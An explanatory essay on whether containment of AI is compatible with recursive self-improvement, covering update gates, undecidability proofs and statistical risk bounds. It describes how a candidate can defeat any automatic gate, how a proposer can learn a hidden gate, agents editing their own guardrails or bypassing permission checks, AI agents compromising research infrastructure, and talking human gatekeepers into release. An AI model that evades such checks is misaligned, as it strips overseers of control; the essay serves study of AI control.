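# Whether Containment and Recursive Self-Improvement Are Fundamentally Incompatible

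## What the two ideas mean and why they seem to conflict

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing the next ones. Containment is any restraint on what an AI system can do or change that does not depend on the system's good will. The two are in tension because engineers build a restraint for a particular system, and recursive self-improvement keeps replacing that system. Some researchers conclude that a developer has to choose between them, while others conclude that careful design allows both. Part of the disagreement is over words, because "recursive self-improvement" has changed its meaning since the 1960s and "incompatible" can stand for at least three separate claims.

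### From Good's machine to a research process

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

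The last step needs a premise that Good did not spell out, because each machine might improve on its predecessor by less and less until the series flattens out. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next generation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the condition into economic terms. In its model, if human labour and computing power stay constant, progress speeds up by itself only when a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the pace of further gains by more than 1 percent. Below that threshold, AI can still help to build better AI, but growth slows down. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, and the problem of containment arises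 either way.

Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 and 2008, and perhaps with coining it. They also complain that people use it inconsistently. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Yampolskiy defined it strictly, separating it from two things that software already did. A computer virus may rewrite its own code to avoid detection without getting better at anything. Other programs improve by tuning themselves against a fixed measure, but their gains soon shrink to nothing. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, might gain 20 percent when an engineer runs it on its own code, 3 percent on the next pass, and nothing after a few more. A recursively self-improving system would have to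 improve its own ability to improve. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

That picture involves one program rewriting its own code. Yampolskiy also allowed for an "indirect" form, in which an AI system works with human scientists or other AI systems, but he hesitated to call it self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stayed the same. Usage has since moved much closer to the indirect form. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to any process in which AI assists its own research and development, with "self" meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) counts researchers, laboratories, computers, evaluation procedures and whole organisations as possible parts of the improving system. AI companies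 use the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" in a laboratory where people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Containment depends on whether the thing improving itself is a single program or a whole research process. An engineer can at least imagine isolating a single program, but a research process has no such clear boundary. Its successor may come out of a new training run and share no code with the system that helped to design it, so isolating the old program would not contain the new one. OpenAI ran into a mild form of this difficulty in August 2026. After preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company allowed Astra to run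 only in higher-security environments. The restriction on Astra held, but the research largely continued with other models. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, and other models made up about 85 percent of that decrease.

### The loop, and how far people are out of it

Recursive self-improvement repeats the same steps whatever the system consists of. Someone or something proposes an update, which is a change to the system's code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its training data or its training procedure. The update is tested, and a procedure called a gate accepts or rejects it. If accepted, the update is applied, and the resulting successor helps propose the next one.

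Anthropic runs a small improvement loop whenever it releases a model. Its staff give the model, Claude, some code that trains a much smaller AI model, and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The loop is not recursive, because the staff set the goal and the measure of success beforehand and the faster code does not go back into Claude. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) classifies improvement by what an update can change. An agent that revises an answer and then forgets the revision has improved only locally. One that stores a new skill or tool for later sessions has adapted persistently. Development becomes recursive when an update modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates, so the checks that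 decide which updates to accept can themselves change.

Loop closure, a separate matter, is the degree to which AI proposes, tests, selects and installs changes without people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) is the fullest survey of it, and sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by who checks the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads a coding assistant's code before accepting it. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result picks the changes, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. In nearly all of the papers, a human is on the loop and the standard of judgement is fixed and outside the system. The survey calls this bounded self-refinement, as opposed to open-ended self-improvement,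 where the system can also alter the standard.

The count covers only the open literature, and Chen and colleagues point out that practice inside the leading laboratories is visible only through what they publish. Of the published systems, they consider A-Evolve-Training the closest to a closed loop. It ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop, proposing changes to the data and training recipe, launching the runs, reading the results and deciding what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while external results were not improving, and it began to count a high internal score against a candidate. People had still chosen the objective and the range of permitted changes, so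 the loop was bounded even though it was closed.

### Forms of containment

Containment has to hold even when training has failed to give a model good aims, so such training doesn't count as containment. Isolation is the oldest form of containment. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers (closed-off software environments) after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with heavy additional restrictions. Monitoring means watching what a system does while it runs, and OpenAI extended the coverage of its monitoring systems in the same period. Limits on computing power restrict how much training or experimenting can happen, and a pause reduces that limit to zero for a particular activity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it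 meant to deploy.

Two further forms of containment deal with self-modification directly. A developer can prevent any update from changing some parts of a system. Yampolskiy suggests the encoded goals and the module that verifies changes as candidates, but leaves open whether such a system could keep improving. Or the developer can use a gate, which requires approval for each change. At Anthropic, a version of Claude automatically reviews proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before the changes can be merged.

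The location of a restraint matters as much as what it forbids. Chen and colleagues describe a line of work on the danger of placing controls inside the software environment where an agent runs, since an agent with enough access to that environment could edit its own guardrails. Moving the controls outside removes this weakness but does not make them any better at evaluating an update that a more capable system has written.

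### Sound and complete gates

A sound gate never accepts a bad update, and a complete gate never rejects a good one.

Suppose an AI system maintains a program that sorts customer records, and every code change must pass a gate of 200 automatic tests. One change makes the program faster but silently drops a record whenever two customers share a name. No test includes two customers with the same name, so the change passes, which means the gate is not sound. Another change also makes the program faster and is correct, but it lists customers from the same town in a different, equally acceptable order. It fails because one old test compares the output letter by letter with a stored copy. Since the gate rejects a good change, it is not complete either. More tests would fix the first problem but might well make the second worse.

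Published systems work much like this simple example. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) lists 45 self-improvement systems, of which 31 get their feedback from something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The other 14 depend on a reward from the environment or on an outcome that has no answer key. Real gates also miss errors. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old code changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

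Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give the definitions in mathematical form. Let *p* be the current system and *q* the proposed successor. Let *J* be a system's true score, which may be something no computer could ever calculate, and let *V*(*p*, *q*) be the gate's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Then:

- the gate is sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 always implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*);
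- the gate is complete if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) always implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1.

Either property is trivial to get alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

Authors define a bad update differently. Moser and colleagues mean one that fails to improve the system, while Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, means one that is unsafe. An update could make a system much more capable and also more dangerous, and a gate that is sound in the first sense could let it through. Applying a result about one kind of soundness to the other therefore requires an additional argument.

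The gate also has a harder task than many other checks. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of check. A predictor forecasts from a given input whether a run will execute a dangerous program, a filter inspects each request as the agent makes it, and a certificate certifies that the agent will never create such a program. A gate for updates is closest to a certificate because it has to assess, before installation, everything the successor might later do, including the updates the successor will propose.

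### What "incompatible" can mean

In the strictest sense, "fundamentally incompatible" means that no gate can stop every bad update and pass every good one. This is a logical claim, so it needs a proof. A good track record can't refute it, because a gate that has judged ten thousand updates correctly may still fail on another. Moser and colleagues prove a version of the claim for automatic gates that must always reach a verdict on programs of unlimited running time. The remaining question is whether the proof's assumptions fit any system that people will build.

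Someone can accept that safe gates exist but object that any gate strict enough to be safe would reject so many good updates, or take so long over each one, that nobody would tolerate it. Scrivens formalizes part of this objection by asking whether the total risk over endless updates can stay finite while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit. The answer depends on the type of gate. A classifier gate judges updates by statistical signs and makes some errors, while a verifier gate accepts an update only with a proof that it has a stated property. Gates also create practical problems that no theorem covers. Anthropic, for example, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that AI writes most of the code. Settling the objection requires measuring how many good updates a gate rejects and how much delay it causes, and knowing how much of each companies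 and governments will accept, which depends on what their rivals do.

The remaining claim is that safeguards may work on the system they were built for but fail after enough updates because of drift, a gradual movement away from the intended goal or safeguards. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The harm ends with the task if the agent keeps nothing, but if it stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again, a later model trained on those records may inherit the shortcut. Anthropic similarly worries that rare cases of misalignment in today's models, in which a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, could compound as models build their successors. Testing a single version cannot show whether safeguards will last, so researchers would have to follow one line of systems through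 many updates and repeat the same safety tests at each stage. They would also need to record where each change came from, because similar failures in several descendants may come from a common cause rather than inheritance, as Gong and colleagues note.

These are different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. A gate that rejects one good update in a thousand is incomplete, but few people would mind the loss. A reliable gate that takes few resources to run may stop working after two hundred updates because the systems it evaluates have changed. A safeguard might keep working through every update but be so slow that a company racing its competitors switches it off.

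## The argument that an effective restraint must stop self-improvement

The oldest argument for incompatibility is that a developer must choose between restraint and improvement because an overseer can understand only so much. If a gate accepts only updates that the overseer understands well enough to know are safe, the system can never improve beyond what the overseer can follow, even if it might otherwise surpass its makers. If the gate also accepts updates that the overseer does not understand, improvement can continue, but the gate no longer restrains it.

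The idea that an effective restraint must stop self-improvement was an intuition long before anyone offered a proof. The later proofs concern automatic procedures that must judge every possible program, and the dispute is largely over whether a real restraint has to do that.

### The dilemma before the proofs

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued that neither rules nor barriers would work. To explain why physical confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters'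 time. Over several years of thinking, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

Vinge's objection to rules is closer to the dilemma. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machine. His argument is about competition more than logic, since it accepts that a restrained machine could exist and work.

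In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof singularity", in which AI systems would improve inside a simulated world that nothing could leave. But people want something from the system. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) restates this objection, arguing that a machine with no information about the real world cannot help with any real problem, so complete imprisonment is useless in practice. Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, because people could study how those systems behave before giving them more access. His version of the dilemma therefore leaves room for an imperfect, temporary restraint.

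Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gave the dilemma its most extended treatment. He took recursively self-improving superintelligence as his test case because a method that could control this hardest case could also control easier ones. He distinguished four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that a workout would be beneficial. At each stage, the machine's judgement replaces more of the person's. Yampolskiy expects autonomy to grow and human control to shrink as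 capability increases, although he allows that a developer could trade some capability for some control and still have a very useful system.

His formal argument against explicit control is weak. It holds that no machine can be under complete explicit control because none can carry out the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying it. This shows only that nothing can carry out a self-contradictory order. A developer loses nothing by never giving that order, and a gate that rejects an update does not rely on the system's obedience.

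Yampolskiy has a better argument from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one, which is very nearly the dilemma itself. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and many useful restraints are cruder. A circuit breaker prevents fires without modeling the appliances on the circuit, by cutting the current when it passes a limit. A cap on computing power works much like this.

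The dilemma also conflates understanding how an update works with checking that it has some property. Few people could find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they are right. If safety could be checked this easily, an overseer could approve updates far beyond their own abilities. Nobody has a comparably short test for whether a program is harmless, and the formal version of the argument begins with the question of whether any such test could exist.

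### The proof from the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will finish or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and every input. A standard version of the proof supposes that a perfect predictor exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, loops forever if the predictor answers "halts", and halts if it answers "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

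Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. A function *Harm*(*R*, *D*) has to decide whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. A second function, *Control*(*R*, *D*), blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. The proof that *Harm* cannot exist goes as follows:

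1. Suppose that *Harm* always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. The program runs in isolation, so running it does no harm to anyone.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I* and afterwards, if that run ever finishes, executes a routine that certainly harms people.
4. *HaltHarm* harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise it never reaches the harmful routine.
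5. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*. The answer "harmful" means that *T* halts on *I*, and the answer "harmless" means that it runs for ever.
6. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no program can do this, so *Harm* does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If *R* might run any program, then judging *R* is as hard as judging all programs, and no algorithm can contain it in every case.

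Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke a more general result, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines of code. It does apply to "harms people" and "displays superintelligence", and from the latter case Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

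Their definition of containment is stricter than the everyday one. A machine locked in a vault forever harms nobody, but it does not count as contained, because the control must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. This requires a gate that is both sound and complete. The proof does not apply to a restraint that blocks all harmful programs along with some harmless ones.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

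The proof does not involve self-improvement. *R* is a fixed program with no predecessor or successor, and the argument would apply equally to telephone software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, observing that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch, yet people use phones every day with good reason for confidence. They doubt that the same practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how adaptable such a machine would be, and the theorem does not support it.

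The main objection came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for checking arbitrary programs, while engineers deal with particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easier to check.

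The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use themselves, shows that a problem no algorithm can solve in general may still be solved in a particular case, though this can take decades. Among Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape when it halts. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. Two researchers found the record-holder for five states in 1989; it runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, when about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would be much harder to analyse than these tiny programs. In 2024, 35 years after the record-holder was found, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that it was the five-state busy beaver.

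Alfonseca and colleagues argue that limiting the kinds of program a machine may run would not work for a superintelligence. Engineers already use formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, in areas such as train scheduling, but it works only for highly restricted classes of program and input. They expect a superintelligence to fall outside any such class, because programmers would write it in a fully general language and give it powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. They think such a design is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

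CSER replies that being able to run any program is different from running arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons. An AI system likewise needs only the routines that help with its task, and engineers could build it so that it never runs arbitrary ones. This reply seems logically right, since hard problems are not arbitrary problems, but it is incomplete as engineering. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice. Its advice to write easily checked code is also hard to follow for the systems that matter most today, because nobody writes a large neural network line by line.

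In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They argue that developers should therefore choose architectures that guarantee alignment from the start, instead of trying to establish it afterward. They also call for a guarantee that the model always stops after a finite number of steps, because the undecidability proofs depend on programs that might never finish.

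Fox raises another objection to the use of Rice's theorem. A machine could write a secret on its working tape, erase it, and then produce exactly the same output as a harmless machine. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a machine's input-output behavior, which is identical in the two machines, so whether an algorithm could detect this sort of leak remains an open question. The objection is correct but of little help to a developer, because Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if it is defined only by outputs, as it originally was, and suspects that the broader kind is undecidable too.

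Researchers who argue that containment is impossible still recommend imperfect forms of it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) added a passage on approximate solutions to the journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, noting that computer scientists already use them for other undecidable problems. At best, they write, people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider applies the argument to recursively self-improving systems. Haider defines complete control as predicting everything a system will do and ensuring that it meets its safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this is unattainable and recommends working on imperfect containment instead, with monitoring while the system runs and people able to intervene.

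### From a fixed program to an update

Two papers from 2026 add the missing element, self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents it as a function that takes a system's present program and returns its next one. Even when the present program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the next one will be. Rice's theorem also applies to the next program, because "remains safe after the next modification" is another property that some programs have and others lack.

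Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. Having a second AI system supervise the first would not help, because a system able to audit a general system must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. Melo and colleagues' halting requirement would not help either. A finite machine that always halts can be checked in principle, even if the check takes impossibly long. But a self-modifying system might become any finite machine, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures.

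This is a mathematical version of the informal dilemma that a system can have a lasting certificate or be general, but not both. However, the theorem shows only that no algorithm works for every changing system, which leaves open whether some changing systems can have a lasting certificate. For example, a chess program might rewrite itself without limit but send every output through a fixed filter that it cannot alter and that passes only legal moves. A single proof about the filter would guarantee that all later versions play legal chess. Gumbau Mezquita would class this design as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair for chess, but the argument then depends on the definition of "general", as the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues depended on the definition of superintelligence. The remaining engineering questions are how much a useful system can improve behind a fixed barrier and whether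 anyone can write a filter for harms that are harder to define than an illegal move.

Moser and colleagues put the gate itself into the model. Their Theorem 1 uses a deliberately simple score: *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p*, given the input 0, halts and outputs 1, and it is 0 otherwise. The current program *p* outputs 0 and so scores 0. The gate *V* is any program that always halts with a verdict. Now consider a candidate *q* that runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q* and then does the following:

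- If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, *q* outputs 0. Its score is 0, no better than before, so the gate has accepted a bad update and is not sound.
- If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0, *q* outputs 1. Its score is 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete.

The candidate contains the gate and does the opposite of whatever the gate recommends. It is therefore good if rejected and bad if accepted, so either verdict is wrong, however intelligent the gate is.

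The programmer can make *q* run the gate on its own code, even though that code is unfinished while the programmer is writing it. This follows from the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. Kleene proved that for any mechanical procedure *f* that turns the code of one program into the code of another, some program *e* always behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). Here, let *f*(*e*) be the program that runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *e*) and outputs the opposite of the verdict. Writing *f*(*e*) only involves inserting the text of *e* into a template, so the procedure works for every *e*. By the theorem, there is therefore a *q* that behaves like *f*(*q*), which is the candidate the proof requires.

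Moser and colleagues show that the same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. The argument also covers safety, because a candidate could act safely if the gate rejects it and dangerously if the gate accepts it. They acknowledge that, for a gate judging one candidate at a time, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They regard it as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the check instead of doing what the check is meant to measure. They also provide versions of their proofs of both main theorems for the proof checker Lean.

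### Search, chance and secrecy

A developer could make progress without a verdict on every candidate if the gate could find one real improvement in any list of proposals that contained one. Theorem 2 rules this out as well, even if the search procedure can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal is a program *q* and whose other proposals are all copies of the current program. When *q* runs, it carries out the search itself and checks the result. If the search picked *q*, then *q* outputs 0, so the search chose a program that is not an improvement. If the search picked anything else or reported that it had found nothing, *q* outputs 1, so the search missed the only improvement on the list. Rice's theorem does not settle this case because it concerns classifying programs, not finding one good example with access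 to the generator's code.

Proposition 1 extends Theorem 1 to gates that toss coins and are wrong with probability at most 1/3 on any given pair of programs, even though a candidate cannot do the opposite of a verdict that depends on a coin toss. Such a gate always halts, so it has only finitely many possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program could simulate all of them, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that probability is at least one half. This program would be a deterministic gate that is both sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out.

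Proposition 1 is compatible with the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues hope for. An error rate is an average over the programs a gate meets, whereas Proposition 1 rules out a ceiling on the error that holds for every pair. A gate could be right about 999,999 ordinary updates in a million and still have more than a one-in-three chance of misjudging some particular update. The average is a good guide as long as updates are chosen independently of the gate's weaknesses. But a proposer that learns which updates get through will tend to produce more of the ones the gate misjudges.

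Keeping the gate's code secret prevents a proposer from copying it into a candidate, but it does not restore the guarantee. For each gate, the failing candidate exists whether or not anyone can find it, and something else might produce it by accident. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy weakens with use, because a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate by sending it queries, tracking what it accepts and rejects, or reading its comments.

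Secrecy is especially hard to maintain where AI both writes and reviews code, as at Anthropic, because the model that writes an update may well be closely related to the one that reviews it. The writing model might then predict the verdict fairly well without ever seeing the gate. To block the construction entirely, a developer would have to generate candidates with a proposer that gets no feedback from the gate and cannot model it. Such a proposer would have little to learn from, and Moser and colleagues consider this a severe restriction.

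Two further variations fail for simpler reasons. A gate with a memory changes from one query to the next, but in each state it acts as an ordinary gate, so Theorem 1 provides a candidate that defeats it in that state. Dividing the work between a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinating program also fails, because a single program can simulate all three.

### Where the theorems stop

Only the combination of soundness and completeness is impossible. A developer who cares more about safety can give up completeness, for example by using a verifier gate that requires proof of improvement. Such a gate is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements, though it may also accept infinitely many. The theorem does not establish how large the loss is or whether anybody needed the missed updates.

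The results also concern the worst case. They rule out a gate that judges every conceivable update correctly, and the update that defeats it is a program written to contradict it. That update needs enough time to run the gate inside itself. If the gate checks only what an update does within a fixed time limit, this way of defeating it no longer works, but it then leaves later behaviour unchecked. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not imply that self-improvement or useful gates are impossible.

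A proof that containment and self-improvement are incompatible would have to show much more. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this point, wrote that one way to prove a stable goal system impossible would be to show that an AI system cannot modify itself many times while keeping its decision-making knowably stable and the total probability of failure low. The theorems of Turing, Rice and Kleene don't address that probability. Each theorem rules out a perfect procedure for all programs, but a developer who works on one line of systems and can tolerate some error doesn't need such a procedure.

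The informal dilemma and the theorems have different causes, so the theorems do not confirm the dilemma. The dilemma depends on a gap in ability, where an overseer cannot follow what a more capable system proposes. The theorems depend on self-reference, and they hold regardless of ability. Even a gate far more intelligent than the proposer fails on its contrary candidate. Conversely, a developer who avoided self-reference could still face updates that no reviewer understands.

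They also apply to different gates. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always halts with a computable verdict. They take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the loop. The exemption follows from how they model a gate and is not evidence that people judge updates well. Fox argues that physical systems can compute only what Turing machines can compute. If that includes brains, then a person who always reaches a verdict is also a computable procedure, and some update exists that would fool that person. Constructing that update by the proof's method would require a complete simulation of the person, which is a remote prospect.

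A proposer could do a good deal to sway a human reviewer even without the advantage in speed or intelligence that Vinge imagined. Fox recalls five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI system confined to a text chat and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded in three, with no such advantage. The theorems therefore don't cover a gate that relies on a human reviewer. The original dilemma applies to it again, and the outcome depends on how fast the updates arrive and how hard they are to follow.

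## The statistical argument that bounded risk leaves little room for progress

The computability theorems allow a gate with a small average error rate, but its errors add up over a long run. A gate that accepts one in ten thousand unsafe updates will accept about a hundred if a million are proposed. A developer can limit the total by making the gate stricter as the run goes on, but a stricter gate also rejects more good updates. Scrivens tried to calculate how much progress is still possible under such a limit.

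### Two conditions on an endless run

Scrivens describes a gate at step *n* by two rates. The false acceptance rate, δₙ, is the probability that the gate accepts an update that is in fact unsafe. The true acceptance rate, TPRₙ (for "true positive rate"), is the probability that it accepts an update that is in fact safe. Safe self-improvement then has to meet two conditions:

- bounded risk: the sum of δₙ over all steps is finite;
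- unbounded progress: the sum of TPRₙ over all steps is infinite.

The first sum would be the expected number of unsafe updates accepted if every proposal were unsafe, and the second would be the expected number of safe updates accepted if every proposal were safe. A gate with a constant nonzero error rate, however small, fails the first condition because the errors add up to infinity over endless proposals. A gate that rejects everything fails the second condition because it never accepts a safe update.

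The second condition is looser than it looks, because its sum counts all safe changes, including those that achieve nothing. The first condition treats every unsafe acceptance as permanent, which is right for an update that lets a system disable its own gate but too strict for a bug that engineers find and reverse the next day.

### Why a stricter gate accepts fewer safe updates

A classifier gate accepts or rejects an update based on evidence such as test scores or statistics of the weights. The proof assumes that an unsafe update could produce any evidence that a safe one could. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) gives the full proof. Let *P*⁺ be the distribution of evidence from safe updates, *P*⁻ the distribution from unsafe ones, and *A* the set of evidence that the gate accepts.

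1. By definition, δ = *P*⁻(*A*) and TPR = *P*⁺(*A*).
2. Let *L*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the evidence *x* is to come from a safe update than from an unsafe one. Then TPR is the integral of *L* over *A* with respect to *P*⁻.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, gives TPR ≤ *C* · δ^β.

Here β = (α − 1)/α for some α greater than 1, so β is below 1. The constant *C* is the α-th root of the average of *L*^α over unsafe updates, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. Because the distributions overlap, a gate that accepts safe updates also accepts some unsafe ones, and the overlap limits how many safe updates it can accept at a given false acceptance rate. If the evidence follows two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, then α = 3 gives *C* of about 2.72 and β = 2/3. Cutting the false acceptance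 rate a thousandfold then lowers the ceiling on true acceptances a hundredfold.

If the risk falls as a power law, δₙ ≤ *c*/*n*^*p* with *p* above 1, the total risk stays finite and the bound becomes TPRₙ ≤ *C* · *c*^β / *n*^(*p*β). If α can be large enough to make *p*β exceed 1 while *C* stays finite, the sum of the true acceptance rates is also finite, and progress stops. With a risk of 0.01/*n*² in the example above, the true acceptance rates add up to less than 0.46, so the gate would be expected to accept less than one safe update, however long it runs.

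The argument fails for schedules that fall just fast enough to have a finite sum but more slowly than any such power law, for instance δₙ proportional to 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²). Raising those terms to a power below 1 makes their sum infinite, so the bound no longer limits anything. For overlapping normal distributions, the best possible classifier on that schedule does keep accepting safe updates forever at a finite total risk, so the two conditions are not incompatible in general. Scrivens concedes that the result for endless runs does not cover such schedules and relies for them on a calculation for runs of finite length.

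### A million updates

Suppose a gate has to judge *N* updates with a total risk budget *B*, and the evidence again follows two normal distributions, now with means Δ standard deviations apart. The best policy spreads the budget evenly, and the most safe updates the gate can expect to accept is

*N* · Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a million updates, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the calculation runs as follows:

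1. The gate may accept one unsafe update in a million.
2. The threshold that does this lies 4.753 standard deviations above the average unsafe update.
3. The average safe update scores one standard deviation higher, so the threshold is 3.753 standard deviations above it.
4. A share of 0.0000872 of safe updates clears that threshold, which makes about 87 in a million.

Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier gate, assuming that the verifier accepts half of all updates and never makes a mistake. A budget of 1 is not especially cautious either. If all one million proposals were unsafe, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63 percent.

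The result depends heavily on the separation. The same formula gives these ceilings for a million updates and a budget of 1:

| Separation between safe and unsafe updates | Most safe updates a classifier gate can expect to accept |
|---|---|
| 0.091 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

The first row uses the largest separation that Scrivens measured in three simulated robots. In the last row, the classifier overtakes the verifier. A developer can move a gate to another row by gathering more evidence. If a single test separates safe from unsafe updates by one standard deviation, the average of 25 independent tests separates them by five. But repeating a test removes only noise, so it does not help detect an update that behaves well in testing and badly after deployment.

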